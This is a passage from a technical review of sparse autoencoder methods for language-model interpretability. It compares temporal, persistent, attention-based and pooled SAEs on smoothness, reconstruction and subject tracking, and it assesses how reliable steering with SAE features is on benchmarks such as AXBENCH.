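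The last variation replaced the contrastive loss with α‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖², which has no mismatched pairs. Constant features would make this loss zero, but the high-level features did not become constant. Their smoothness score rose from 0.09 to 0.16, which is rougher than the 0.12 of the first group in the Matryoshka SAE, which has no temporal term. More features were also in use. The contrastive loss clearly worked better, but this experiment does not show that the alternative fails because features collapse to constants. The weight α may also have mattered, since a value that suits a similarity between 0 and 1 may not suit a squared difference.

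### What the smoothness score measures

The score takes the features that fire at least once in a text and finds the largest jump that each makes between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's own vector:

smoothness of a feature = maximum over t of |a_f(t) − a_f(t − 1)| / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

It then averages over those features and over many texts. Dividing by the change in x allows a feature to change sharply where the model's activations also change sharply.

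| Model | T-SAE, high-level | T-SAE, low-level | Matryoshka, first 20% | Matryoshka, remaining 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Over the whole dictionary, the T-SAE scored 0.12 on Pythia and 0.13 on Gemma, while the baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.14. Temporal training therefore did not make the dictionary smoother overall. It gathered smooth activations in the high-level group and left rougher ones in the low-level group. On Pythia, the low-level group was rougher than either part of the Matryoshka SAE. On Gemma, it was as rough as the first 20 per cent of the Matryoshka SAE, which was that SAE's rougher part.

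A feature can have a low score without persisting, because the score depends on the size of its activations. Suppose that x changes by 20 at every token. One feature is off for two tokens, then rises to 6 and stays there for the rest of the passage. Its largest jump is 6, so its score is 6/20, or 0.30. Another feature alternates between 1 and 0 throughout. Its largest jump is 1, so its score is 1/20, or 0.05, and it counts as six times smoother than the feature that persists.

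Taking the maximum ignores how often a feature jumps. A feature that switches on once gets the same score as one that switches on and off fifty times if their largest jumps are equal. A large jump is also more likely in a longer text.

Bhalla and colleagues report three other scores in an appendix, and multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant changes none of them. The Fourier score divides the strength of the fast half of a feature's frequencies by that of the slow half. The wavelet score repeatedly splits the activations into averages and differences of neighbouring values, then divides the strength of the differences by that of the averages. For both scores, lower means smoother. The multiscale score compares the variance of the activations before and after averaging over a window of eight tokens. Its values are all well above 1, so it must be the original variance divided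 by the smoothed one, and lower means smoother here too.

| Score | T-SAE, high-level | T-SAE, low-level | Matryoshka, first 20% | Matryoshka, remaining 80% | T-SAE, all | Matryoshka, all | BatchTopK, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Wavelet | 3.85 | 13.96 | 7.94 | 9.17 | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.99 |
| Multiscale | 3.17 | 8.21 | 5.87 | 4.99 | 5.42 | 5.59 | 6.22 |

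Bhalla and colleagues do not name the model for these figures, but the main scores printed beside them match those for Gemma. The T-SAE's high-level features are smoother than its low-level ones by all three measures, so scale alone does not explain the difference on that model. The high-level features are also smoother than the Matryoshka SAE's first group, by roughly a factor of two on the wavelet and multiscale scores but only very slightly on the Fourier score.

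Two simple cases help show how smooth the features are in absolute terms. A feature that fires at a single token has equal strength at all frequencies, so its Fourier score is about 1. Averaging over eight tokens cuts its variance to about an eighth, so its multiscale score is about 8. A feature that stays level for hundreds of tokens has a Fourier score close to 0 and a multiscale score close to 1. The low-level group, at 0.91 and 8.21, looks much like isolated spikes. The high-level group is smoother, but its Fourier score of 0.75 is still far from a steady feature's.

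The average counts a feature that fires once in a text as heavily as one that is active throughout. A few long-lived features could therefore dominate the plots of the spliced texts even if many high-level features fire only briefly. A feature in the high-level group may not persist, so anyone choosing one for steering would have to check its activations.

### Retraining by another group

Luo and his co-authors trained their own T-SAEs on the same layers of the same two models, using about 500 million tokens for each. On Gemma, the smoothness scores matched the original to two decimal places, at 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group. On Pythia, the order was reversed, with the high-level group scoring 0.18 and the low-level group 0.11, compared with 0.09 and 0.17 in the original. The stated uncertainty was only 0.01.

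One known difference is that Luo and his co-authors multiplied the high-level reconstruction term by 0.2 and the full one by 0.8, whereas the loss Bhalla and colleagues print gives both the same weight. The lower weight reduces the penalty when the high-level features reconstruct the vector poorly on their own, which could change the scale of their activations. That might raise the smoothness score without making the features any less persistent. No scale-free scores are available for the retrained T-SAEs, so the cause is still unknown. Whatever the cause, the T-SAE's objective does not guarantee that the high-level group will be smoother by the main score.

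*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that the high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in empirical persistence. This result matters more than the smoothness score for steering by plain addition, because a steadier encoder does not guarantee that the signal along a feature's decoder direction lasts longer.

The temporal loss also had somewhat larger drawbacks in the retraining. On Gemma, the T-SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the Matryoshka SAE and 73 per cent for BatchTopK. Only 75 per cent of its features ever fired on the test data, compared with 87 per cent for the Matryoshka SAE and 92 per cent for BatchTopK. In the original comparison, the T-SAE had used more of its features on Gemma than either baseline.

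### Costs and limits

T-SAE training needs the preceding token's vector for every token in the batch, so the same memory holds half as many pairs as single tokens. Bhalla and colleagues split features into just two groups, fast and slow. They suggest adding levels for sentences, paragraphs and whole books, but each level would need more memory and computation. Their largest T-SAE, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, received a fifth of the usual training, and they checked it only by plotting how its features cluster.

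The designer must also decide in advance how many features will be slow. In the ablations, moving from a 20:80 to a 50:50 split changed the context and part-of-speech results by almost a tenth. Luo et al. object that a fixed partition builds the experimenter's expectations into the features.

Temporal training also does not fix feature absorption. The mean absorption fraction was 0.24 for the T-SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, with a spread of 0.16 for both. In Bhalla and colleagues' table, the T-SAE averages 2.19 split features and the Matryoshka SAE 1.96, although they write that the T-SAE has fewer.

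The temporal and reconstruction terms also compete, because both use the same small number of active features. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this competition in a version of the T-SAE that compares adjacent video frames instead of adjacent words. This version keeps the 20:80 split, and the weight on the contrastive term sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and features that suit a particular task.

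### Uses outside steering

Besides steering with the T-SAE, Bhalla and colleagues used it to examine an Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot replies, in which people had marked the reply they preferred. They compared the average feature activations of rejected and chosen replies over the first 1,000 examples. As expected, features such as "crime and malicious activities" were more active in rejected replies. So were "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", which led the researchers to find a bias in the data toward shorter replies. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. When one reply was harmful and the other merely unhelpful, raters had consistently preferred the unhelpful one, which was often a single short sentence.

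The Matryoshka SAE identified apparently unrelated features, such as "specific bicycle components". But the fifteen T-SAE features with the largest differences also included "the word the" and "phone numbers", and the first on the list was labelled "varied text concepts".

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies a T-SAE to models that learn mathematics through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The researchers trained one T-SAE, froze it and used it to track features linked to reasoning during the models' training. Training brought out 35 features only on hard problems, 5 only on easy ones and 4 only on medium ones.

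They then used the activations of the reasoning features to adjust the training signal. The resulting model averaged 38.4 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.7 per cent for ordinary training on the full dataset. Most of the gain came from the AIME 2024 competition, where the score rose from three of 30 problems to five (10 to 16.67 per cent).

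## What other methods build persistence into features?

A trained T-SAE still encodes each token separately, but four other designs compute a feature's value from several tokens. One gives every feature a memory, another predicts each activation vector from earlier ones, and two encode the average of the model's activations over a stretch of text.

### A memory for each feature

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, published in July 2026, keeps an ordinary BatchTopK encoder, which produces an activation a(t) for each feature at token t. The SAE then mixes this activation into a running state:

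h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

The decoder rebuilds the residual-stream vector from the states h(t) instead of from the activations. Each feature has its own persistence coefficient λ, which is learned in training and limited to between 0 and 0.999. A feature's state starts at zero at the beginning of each text and carries forward only that feature's own past values.

If a feature has λ = 0.9 and fires once with an activation of 10, its state is 1.0 at that token, then 0.9, then 0.81, halving about every 6.6 tokens. If the feature fires at 10 on every token, the state rises from 1.0 to 1.9 to 2.71, passes 5 at the seventh token and 9 at the twenty-second, and levels off at 10. With λ = 0, the state equals the activation, so the feature behaves like one in an ordinary SAE.

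A slow feature therefore retains activation from earlier tokens, but it also responds late to new ones. In this example, only a tenth of the activation reaches the decoder at the first token of a new topic. Training adjusts λ separately for each feature to reduce reconstruction error, raising it when carrying the state forward helps more than the lag hurts and lowering it when the lag does more harm.

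The coefficients add 16,384 numbers to an SAE that already has 25 million parameters for Pythia-160M or 75 million for Gemma 2 2B. Handling the data is a larger burden, because this SAE must train on unbroken sequences, normally of 256 tokens, whereas an ordinary one can train on shuffled tokens. Reading a feature's state at one token also requires running the encoder over the text before it.

### How long the learned memory lasts

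The coefficients vary widely, but most are small. The table converts some of them into half-lives, using ln 0.5 / ln λ.

| Coefficient | Where it occurs | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Median feature, Pythia-160M | 0.3 |
| 0.34 | Median feature, Pythia-12B | 0.6 |
| 0.44 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.8 |
| 0.62 | 95th percentile, Pythia-12B | 1.5 |
| 0.92 | Slowest example feature printed for Gemma 2 2B | 8 |
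| 0.999 | Upper limit | 693 |

On Pythia-160M, about 95 per cent of the features lose more than half their state by the next token. Even the slowest example printed for Gemma, a cosmology feature, keeps only 0.4 per cent of an activation after 64 tokens. Over the same distance, the residual stream's signal along an ordinary feature's direction typically keeps about a quarter of its one-token value. The SAE's memory is too short to explain this persistence, so a slow feature that stays high through a long passage must be triggered repeatedly.

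These short timescales do not come from the starting values. Luo and his co-authors started λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in separate runs on Pythia-160M, and the average after training ranged from 0.16 to 0.18. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median from 0.12 to 0.15. When all the features shared one coefficient, it settled near 0.04, which is almost no memory. With separate coefficients, the median was about 0.13, and a small group of features became much slower.

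Larger models tended to have larger coefficients, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between model size and median coefficient across ten models. Luo and his co-authors suggest that larger models have more capacity to track long contexts, though they did not test this. They used 16,384 features for every model, so the larger models had smaller dictionaries relative to their size, which may have contributed to the correlation.

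The ordering of the coefficients reflects something in the language model. When the researchers sorted features into five groups by λ, the groups with higher coefficients also had higher empirical persistence. That measure uses the residual stream and does not use the SAE's state, so the SAE's memory cannot directly produce the result.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

The Persistent SAE explained 93 per cent of the variance on Pythia and 73 per cent on Gemma, compared with 94 and 73 per cent for BatchTopK. However, its decoder used more non-zero states. About 22 features fired at each token, but activation carried over from earlier tokens brought the number of non-zero states to 476 on Pythia and 560 on Gemma.

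The researchers tested whether this mattered by restricting each decoder to its 20 largest entries. On Pythia, the Persistent SAE stayed close to BatchTopK, at 92.1 per cent against 92.9. On Gemma, it fell to 68.9 per cent, below BatchTopK (71.7) and the Matryoshka SAE (69.4) but above the T-SAE (68.1). With 40 entries, it recovered to 71.8. Most of the smaller entries therefore contribute little, though reconstruction on Gemma needs somewhat more than 20 entries.

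For most comparisons, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* calls the 1 per cent of features with the highest coefficients slow and the half with the lowest coefficients fast. GPT-4o mini described the features and scored the descriptions. Its descriptions of fast features scored 0.93 on Pythia and 0.89 on Gemma, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for slow features.

These scores are based on the activation a(t), before it enters the memory. They show that the tokens that activate a slow feature are harder to describe, but they don't measure how well a description would fit the feature's state. Slower features fired relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, while faster ones fired more on nouns. A feature that updates its record of the topic at commas and full stops would be hard to explain from those tokens alone.

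The printed examples of slow features look like topics, including ethnic discrimination and population studies of cancer. But three of the five Pythia examples cannot belong to the slowest 1 per cent, where their table lists them, because their coefficients are between 0.37 and 0.38, below the 95th percentile of about 0.44.

### Tracking the subject across spliced questions

In a better test of the slow features, the researchers joined equal-length segments from different MMLU subjects and trained a probe to identify the subject at each token. They held out whole source documents for testing and scored the probe by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a token from the right subject above a token from another subject.

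The table shows results on Gemma when the probe could use only a fraction of the features. The middle rows are for an already trained BatchTopK SAE with a moving average added without retraining the encoder.

| Representation | Order in which features are added | 0.5% of features | 1% | 10% | 100% | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Random | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 73% |
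| BatchTopK, then averaging with λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 33% |
| BatchTopK, then averaging with learned λ | Slowest first | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 73% |

The slowest 0.5 per cent of the Persistent SAE's features, about 82, identified the subject almost as well as the whole dictionary. Features chosen using the subject labels did only slightly better. The SAE was trained without subject labels and nobody had labelled the slow features, so λ is a useful guide to which features carry information about the subject.

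However, plain averaging achieved the best score in the table. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE, smoothed with λ = 0.9 for every feature, reached 0.91 when the probe could use all its features. The subject information was already present in ordinary features, and smoothing made it easier for the probe to detect, but the reconstruction was very poor. The Persistent SAE instead concentrates the information in a few features while keeping the reconstruction accurate. Learning the timescales afterwards, with the encoder frozen, did not achieve this.

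Luo and his co-authors also found that groups of features carry subject information more than single features do. For each feature, they identified eight partners that often fired within 16 tokens of it. They then followed one document with another on either the same subject or a different one. The partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature showed a smaller difference, and randomly chosen features with similar firing rates and coefficients showed none.

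### Splitting each vector into an expected part and a new part

Temporal Feature Analysis, from Lubana and colleagues, takes account of earlier tokens before it looks for sparse features. It applies the independence prior only to what is left after subtracting whatever the context can supply:

xₜ = D z_pred + D z_new

Both parts share a single dictionary of directions, D. Attention, the operation transformers use to combine information across tokens, computes z_pred. It compares the current token with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. The method then scales this average to fit xₜ as closely as possible and subtracts it from xₜ. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder describes the remainder with a few features, z_new.

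For example, suppose the weighted average of the past decodes to (3.5, 0.5) and the current vector is (4, 1.5). The best scale is 1.18, which makes the predicted part (4.13, 0.59). The remainder is (−0.13, 0.91), at right angles to the prediction. The context accounts for nearly all the current vector's length, so the sparse features have only a small vector left to encode.

The "predictable" part of the current vector xₜ is what a blend of earlier tokens can reproduce once xₜ is known. The method does not forecast xₜ without seeing it, because xₜ helps choose the attention weights and sets the scale.

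The training loss is the reconstruction error of the two parts together plus a sparsity penalty on z_new alone, so z_pred can have any number of active entries.

### What the two parts captured

On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predicted part made up about 80 per cent of the reconstruction by size but explained only 17 per cent of the variance on its own. The new part made up about 20 per cent by size and explained 66 per cent of the variance.

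These figures are consistent because variance measures departures from the average vector. A large component that barely changes from token to token adds much to the activations' size but almost nothing to their variance. The predicted part therefore seems to contain much of this stable component, along with a smaller amount of information that changes with the text.

Lubana and colleagues measured how similar each part was to the slow and fast components of the model's activations on short stories. The predicted part scored 0.75 for the slow component and 0.18 for the fast one, while the new part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored around 0.36 and 0.54, so the method separated two kinds of information that those SAEs mix.

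They then tested whether the predicted part follows events, using 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events. After subtracting the average, they found that the predicted parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event. Ordinary SAEs and the new part generally gave low similarity even within an event.

In chat transcripts, the predicted part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and traced a fairly smooth path through each conversation. The path's tortuosity, a measure of how much it winds, was about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for ordinary SAEs and the new part. These activations came from Gemma's chat-tuned version, although the researchers had trained everything on the base version.

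Some of this smoothness follows from the design. The predicted parts at tokens 101 and 102 both blend nearly the same earlier tokens, so they will tend to be similar unless the weights change sharply. The event boundaries are more informative than the smooth paths, because blending alone would blur the boundaries. For the predicted part to change quickly at a boundary, the attention step has to move its weight from the old event to the new one.

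The predicted part holds the slow information in a dense code, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a short list of persistent features to label and select. Luo et al. trained their own version and counted about 2,660 non-zero entries per token on Pythia and 3,680 on Gemma, of which only 20 came from the new, sparse part. Lubana et al. applied automated interpretability to the sparse part and found features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang.

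### Size, reconstruction and training stability

The retrained version can be compared directly because *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses 16,384 features and about 500 million training tokens for every method. The interpretability scores below cover the whole dictionary, except for Temporal Feature Analysis, where they cover only the new part.

| Model | Method | Parameters (millions) | Variance explained | Interpretability score |
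|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 25 | 94% | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | Persistent SAE | 25 | 93% | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | Temporal Feature Analysis | 1,086 | 91% | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 76 | 73% | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Persistent SAE | 76 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal Feature Analysis | 1,112 | 62% | 0.78 |

The attention step accounts for about 1.07 billion of the parameters because it works on vectors of 16,384 numbers instead of the model's shorter ones. When used on Pythia, the interpretation tool is several times larger than the model itself.

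The Gemma result conflicts with the original one, in which Temporal Feature Analysis matched BatchTopK. Lubana and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, twice as many as in the Gemma experiment, and an attention step of this size may need more data. They also found that a version with much smaller attention matrices reconstructed about as well, so the method does not require as many parameters as the table lists.

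Training can also fail. The two parts compete to explain the same vector, and the sparse part usually explains more of it at first because reconstruction is easier than prediction. In successful runs, the predicted part later explains more. In some runs, the sparse part suddenly became dominant again and left the predicted part useless. This failure was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest a loss that trains the predicted part on the whole vector and the sparse part only on the remainder, which would remove the competition.

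### Averaging over a turn

In June 2026, Der and colleagues took a simpler route. They average the residual-stream vectors over a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ xₜ

where T is the set of tokens in the turn. Averaging weakens anything that occurs at only a few tokens. In a 200-token reply, a direction with strength 1 at every token still has strength 1 in the average. A direction with strength 50 at one token and zero elsewhere falls to 0.25. The SAE therefore has more reason to spend its features on topic and style than on single words.

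Each feature gets one activation for the whole turn. Der and colleagues assign that value to every token in the turn, so their displays highlight every word of a reply equally. The feature therefore persists through the whole turn, but its value doesn't show where in the turn the evidence for it is. The same value could come from a weak signal throughout or a strong one in a single paragraph.

Running the trained SAE on individual tokens doesn't solve this. The researchers measured error as a share of the vector's squared length, so outputting all zeros would score 1. The turn-averaged SAE had an error of 0.097 on averages but 1.80 on single tokens, worse than outputting zeros. An ordinary SAE had an error of 0.162 on tokens and 0.355 on averages.

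A nested variant, like a Matryoshka SAE, has an inner group of features. This group must reconstruct the average across tokens, while the full set reconstructs each token. The variant's reconstruction errors were 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, and its features have a separate activation at each token. The researchers also tried two separate SAEs, one for the average and one for each token's difference from it. This gave larger errors and removed the link between the two sets of features, because adding the same vector to every token changes the average but not the differences.

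Training the turn-averaged SAE takes little compute because it uses 1.58 million averages instead of 266 million token vectors. One pass over the chat data took about an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs. All the SAEs had 32,768 features, with about 128 active per input.

### Describing a reply and telling replies apart

To evaluate the features, Der and colleagues gave a judge model lists of feature descriptions for 2,000 replies. For the ordinary SAE, they built each reply's list from either the sum or the maximum of each feature's activations over the tokens.

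One task was to pick the right reply from ten candidates. The ordinary SAE's list did best with the maximum, at 95.0 per cent, and reached 87.0 with the sum. The turn-averaged SAE scored 73.9 per cent. Averaging removes rare words, which identify a text very well.

In another task, a judge was given a summary with 24 fields, such as topic, tone and purpose, and decided which of two lists described a reply more completely. Turn-averaged features won 87.9 per cent of the comparisons, but the result depends heavily on the judge. In a separate check, the win rate was 83 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63 per cent with Haiku 4.5. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, its rate dropped to 49 per cent, which is no better than chance.

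They therefore added a measure that doesn't use a judge, based on the similarity between the feature descriptions and the summary fields. Turn-averaged features again scored highest, but only narrowly, at 0.663 against 0.647 for the ordinary SAE's summed features. The advantage in completeness is consistent across the measures, but its size is uncertain.

The features also worked on much longer texts. For a 30,000-token research paper about rendering grass, the turn-averaged list included computer graphics, which was absent from the ordinary SAE's list. Der and colleagues chose this paper and one other document from about 50, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

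Averaging also shrinks attribution graphs, which map the estimated effects of features on one another and on the model's output. For ten turns totalling 250 tokens, with 128 features at each of four layers, a graph has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. The smaller graphs explained less of the model's computation than graphs from the ordinary SAE, and the nested SAE's graphs explained the most.

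### Pooling over chunks

A turn may be one sentence or several pages. *Beyond Token Scale*, from September 2026, instead uses chunks of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens from ordinary documents. The researchers take two neighbouring chunks, A and B, and run the language model on each separately, so that nothing in A can influence the activations in B. They average the activations within each chunk to get μ_A and μ_B. Three designs then use these averages differently:

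- Mean-Chunk encodes μ_A and reconstructs μ_A.
- Cross-Chunk encodes μ_A and predicts μ_B, and does the same in the other direction.
- Joint-Chunk uses all its features to reconstruct μ_A and the first half of them to predict μ_B.

Mean-Chunk applies turn averaging to a different unit of text. Cross-Chunk changes the training objective by using the features of one chunk (A) to predict another (B). If both chunks describe the same volcano in different words, A's subject helps a lot in predicting B, but its exact wording helps little. Training can therefore reward a feature that represents the subject even if that feature does little to reconstruct its own chunk.

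An encoded chunk has one activation per feature, so these features cannot show a change within the chunk. For most comparisons with ordinary SAEs and T-SAEs, *Beyond Token Scale* encodes each token with those SAEs and then averages the activations. A weak signal that falls below the threshold at every token does not appear in those averages, but it can be detected when the averaging comes before the encoding.

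All the SAEs had 65,536 features and were trained on the same billion tokens of activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Mean-Chunk explained 93.8 per cent of the variance in chunk averages, but it might not reconstruct individual tokens well, because averaging removes much of the detail that makes them hard to reconstruct.

A judge examined a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary and counted those that responded to a stable concept and not just a phrase or punctuation pattern. Pooling doubled the share of such features, from 17.2 per cent in BatchTopK to 34.8 per cent in Mean-Chunk.

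The difference is clearer in the reasoning tests. The researchers looked for features that detect backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They then rewrote the passages to remove cues such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66 per cent of the rewritten passages, while those from BatchTopK and the T-SAE detected under 5 per cent. On the original passages, the T-SAE had the highest detection rate across the reasoning types.

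Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document. In this test, which used pairs that shared few words, it ranked a chunk's neighbour among the top five candidates 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the T-SAE. It also did best at sorting scientific papers from later years into eight fields, with 82.9 per cent correct. The matching task resembles Cross-Chunk's training, so the classification result is better evidence that its features are more widely useful.

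*Beyond Token Scale* measures a feature's persistence by its lift, which is how often the feature fires in both of two neighbouring chunks minus how often it fires in both of two chunks from different documents. If those rates were 6 and 1 per cent, the lift would be 5 percentage points. Cross-Chunk had the highest lift. The language model processed the chunks separately and carried no information from one to the next, so this persistence comes from content that both passages share.

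### Who decides how long a feature lasts

In a T-SAE, the designer chooses which features should be slow, but the model's activations determine how long they stay on. Temporal Feature Analysis also has a division that the designer sets, but its attention step determines how far back in the text each token draws on. A Persistent SAE learns a decay rate for each feature from the data, but the designer chooses the form of the decay. Because that form is exponential with a fixed rate, a feature fades as quickly in a novel as in a news item. In turn-averaged and chunk-level SAEs, a feature's value lasts until the turn or chunk ends, even if the subject changes halfway through.

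A text might contain a hundred tokens about whales followed by a sentence about tax. If a T-SAE's whale feature stays active during the tax sentence, the language model itself is maintaining that signal, because the encoder has no memory. A Persistent SAE adds back part of its previous state, so its whale feature can stay above zero even if the language model no longer represents whales at all.

Luo and his co-authors point out that both sources of persistence can contribute at once, with the old state decaying while the model's lingering context makes the same feature fire again. They distinguished the two using the four-sentence text on which they also tested the T-SAE. Similarity between the slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects, but similarity between the same features' activations, before the memory was applied, was only 0.03 higher. In that text,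 nearly all the separation between subjects came from accumulating activations inside the SAE.

The smoothness scores support the same conclusion. On Gemma, the slow features' states scored 0.03, far smoother than any baseline, but their activations scored 0.26, rougher than the baselines' 0.13 to 0.15. The scale of the activations may exaggerate their roughness. A feature with λ = 0.9 passes on only a tenth of each new activation, so its activations must be larger to have the same effect on the reconstruction, and larger activations make larger jumps.

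A smooth state can therefore summarize the recent text well without showing that the model holds a steady signal at each token. This matters for steering because the language model computes its next token from the residual stream, not from h(t).

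## How reliable is steering with ordinary SAE features?

Steering with any feature, slow or fast, uses its decoder direction, so the results for ordinary SAE features are a baseline for temporal features. Whether those results are good depends on what "reliable" means. When someone steers a model with a feature labelled "hope", the text may not mention hope at all, or it may mention hope but be gibberish. A setting that works for one question may fail on the next, or have no effect when used with a feature for "anger". A second SAE, trained on the same data from a different random start, may have no "hope" feature. Most published tests cover only one or two of these problems.

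### The AXBENCH comparison

*AXBENCH* tests whether steering makes a concept appear in text that still reads well and answers the question. It covers the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept came from the Neuronpedia label of an SAE feature, and Wu and colleagues steered with that feature. Most of the other methods learned the concept from 144 sample replies, half of which contained it.

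Difference-in-means, the simplest alternative, averages the model's activations over each half and steers along the difference between the two averages. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make replies containing it more likely. LoRA and LoReFT are light forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. For prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and that instruction goes before the user's question.

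The table shows mean overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model and layer | SAE feature | Difference-in-means | ReFT-r1 | LoRA | LoReFT | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.297 | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.701 | 0.698 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.322 | 0.630 | 0.602 | 0.777 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.401 | 0.580 | 0.764 | 1.072 |
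| Average | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.741 | 0.894 |

These numbers are low partly because of the harmonic mean. The marks for concept (c), instruction-following (i) and fluency (f) combine as

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

As any one mark approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and pulls the whole score to zero.

Each mark is 0, 1 or 2, so a reply can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because every nonzero score is at least 1, an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5 per cent of the SAE-steered replies scored above zero on every criterion. For prompting, the share is at least 45 per cent, since no reply can score more than 2.

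Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that it lowered the instruction mark with every steering method. The concept mark mostly kept rising with strength at the later layers, but at the earlier ones it rose and then fell. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) reports similar diminishing returns. As steering of the residual stream grew stronger, the model's next-token probabilities moved rapidly away from their unsteered values, while task success improved less and less.

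SAE features were at a disadvantage in *AXBENCH* because their labels tended to describe single tokens and because the SAEs for the 2B model were trained on its base version, while the experiment steered the instruction-tuned version. But a closer match between feature and concept may not be enough to improve steering. In one variant, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature whose activations best separated sample replies with the concept from those without it. This raised the average detection score (AUROC) from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

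### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers the explanation that the features that fire on a concept are often not the ones that make the model write about it. The paper defines an input score for the first property and an output score for the second.

Both scores use a list of 20 tokens for each feature. These are the tokens that get the highest values when the feature's decoder direction is passed through the model's final normalisation and output matrix. For the input score, Arad and colleagues collect sentences in which the feature activates strongly and compute the share of sentences in which the token with the highest activation is on the list.

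For the output score, they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. Near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability of the feature's best token when the feature is amplified. Computing the score takes one model run per feature and no labelled text.

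Feature 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22, whose listed tokens are forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength led the model to describe a girl in a crowd with messy hair, but at a high strength the model only repeated "hair".

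In a random sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those few gave odd results, such as text full of "lenses" from a feature whose top token was "contact". Bhalla and colleagues trained their T-SAE for Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 of 26, in the half where, by this measure, few ordinary features have much effect on the output.

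### What filtering by output score gains

When Arad and colleagues discarded all features with output scores below 0.9, the number of on-topic tokens per steered text roughly doubled. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. But the test counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. *AXBENCH* is a more independent test, because its judge checks for the concept named in the feature's label. The table gives Arad and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 9B.

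| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over the original score was already present in the unfiltered run. They suggest that the gain without filtering came from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge.

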